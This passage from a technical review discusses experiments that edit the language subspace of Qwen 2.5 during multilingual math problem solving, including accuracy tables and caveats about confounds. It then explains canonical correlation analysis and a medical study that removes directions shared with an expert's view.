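Punglia and colleagues then edited Qwen 2.5 7B while it solved the 250 problems. Their reference edit follows Zhao and colleagues in weakening the language component in the middle layers and strengthening it later. It subtracts 30% of the component in layers 10 to 19 and adds 30% in layers 20 to 27. They applied it only while the model processed the prompt, whereas Shao and colleagues applied their edits only during decoding.

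They compared three ways of computing the component to subtract:

- Orthogonal projection onto the language subspace.
- A LEACE-style oblique projection.
- A variance-weighted edit, which subtracts more in directions where language explains more of the variance.

For a language subspace based on means, the weighted edit computes G(G + V)⁻¹(x − μ), where G is the covariance due to language, V is the covariance due to the problems and noise, and μ is the mean representation. This is the conceptor formula with V in place of λI. If G and V are both diagonal in two directions, and language accounts for 75% of the variance in the first and 25% in the second, the formula gives 75% of the first component and 25% of the second. The edit then subtracts 30% of each result.

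They also varied the number of dimensions and the strength, from half to twice the energy of the reference edit, for a total of 37 configurations. Orthogonal projection gave both the highest accuracy and the highest joint accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is correct and in the language of the question:

| Edit | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
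| Orthogonal, ten dimensions, half energy | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Orthogonal, one dimension, reference energy | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The more elaborate edits therefore had no advantage at any strength. Averaged over languages, 12 of the 37 configurations raised accuracy, but only three raised joint accuracy. One gain in accuracy and one in joint accuracy remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

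The best joint result, a gain of 1.60 points, needs confirmation because Punglia and colleagues chose the configuration on the same problems they used to evaluate it. None of the 37 configurations used a random subspace, so we don't know whether an arbitrary edit of the same size would also have helped. The unedited model also reached the limit of 512 tokens per answer in 79% of its Telugu answers and 37% of its Bengali ones, so an edit could raise accuracy just by making answers shorter.

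### Whether removing language improves reasoning

The edit's gains might come from weakening the language signal that later layers receive. They can't come from making the language unreadable, because even fully erasing the estimated subspaces left it readable.

But the edit with the highest accuracy also made the model answer in the wrong language about a fifth of the time. A simpler explanation, then, is that the model may be better at mathematics in English or Chinese, and the edit may push it towards those languages.

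To test this, Punglia and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the representations. They kept each problem in its original language but replaced the worked examples and the cue for the answer with English or Chinese versions. For Qwen 2.5, the English version raised accuracy by 1.8 points and the Chinese version by 3.4, about as much as the edits did. The share of answers in the right language fell by 65 and 95 points, respectively. Changing the language is therefore enough to produce gains of this size, although this doesn't prove that the edits work the same way.

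One of the two effects can occur without the other. When the prompt for GLM-Z1 had English examples but explicitly asked for an answer in the original language, the model no longer changed languages, but its joint accuracy did not clearly improve. Accuracy was 72.5% in the first run, compared with 70.4% for an ordinary prompt, and 72.0% in the second, compared with 73.8%.

These results don't refute those of Zhao and colleagues, who reported gains in both accuracy and use of the right language. Zhao and colleagues tuned the strength of the edit for each language, while Punglia and colleagues used fixed rules and different settings. The newer experiments show that editing the language subspace changes how the model answers, but not that language information was interfering with its reasoning.

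### Shared directions between two views of the same data

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for shared directions in a different space, one with a dimension for each example. Suppose we have two representations of each of n examples, such as an image and an expert's description of it. Let X and Y be the two data matrices, with one row per example and the mean of each column subtracted. Weight vectors a and b turn these matrices into two lists of n scores, Xa and Yb. CCA finds the weights that make the two lists as correlated as possible, then repeats the search among scores uncorrelated with those it has already found.

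Because the scores have mean zero, their correlation is the cosine of the angle between Xa and Yb as vectors in n dimensions. For example, the scores (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1) have a correlation of ½ and are 60 degrees apart. The canonical correlations are therefore the cosines of the principal angles between the column spaces of X and Y. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) credits this result to Björck and Golub. *CDPA* (2019) describes the two analyses as essentially the same, apart from the inner product.

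These subspaces contain lists of scores, not representations. An invertible linear change to the representations, such as whitening, leaves the column spaces and the canonical correlations unchanged. A correlation of 1 means that the two column spaces intersect, so we can compute the same score exactly from either view. This can happen even if the two views are unrelated. With 300 examples and 200 independent columns in each matrix, both column spaces lie in a 299-dimensional space, so they share at least 101 dimensions.

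*Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) uses CCA to study what a medical model can learn from raw data that an expert's summary leaves out. The method first adds a small multiple of the identity to each covariance matrix to limit accidental correlations. It then removes from the raw representation every direction whose canonical correlation with the expert's view is above a threshold, often 0.4. As in LEACE, the projection is orthogonal only after whitening. But LEACE, with the whole expert view as the concept, would remove every direction that has any correlation with that view.

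In a simple example, the raw data contain four independent factors. The expert's view contains the first exactly, a noisy version of the second with correlation 0.7, and very noisy versions of the other two with correlation 0.3. The exact intersection of the column spaces contains only the first factor, while LEACE removes all four. A correlation threshold of 0.4 removes the first two and keeps the others. This threshold corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees, which would be far too wide for deciding whether two estimates represent the same concept, but here it sets how much overlap with the expert counts as redundant.

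Tello Ayala and colleagues also trained image models with the edit in place, on a similar example. Afterwards, a linear probe explained only 5% of the variance of the second factor, but a quadratic probe explained 82%, so the information was still there in a nonlinear form.

In a medical test, they predicted which patients would stop taking antidepressants, using records from three hospitals left out of training. The AUC was 0.56 to 0.57 with an expert's selection of psychiatric codes, 0.58 to 0.61 when the model also had what remained of the full record after the edit, and 0.59 to 0.62 with the full record alone. The expert's selection therefore misses some predictive information, but we can't infer from this what causes patients to stop. We also can't infer what a model trained without the edit would have relied on, because the networks learned their representations with the edit in place.
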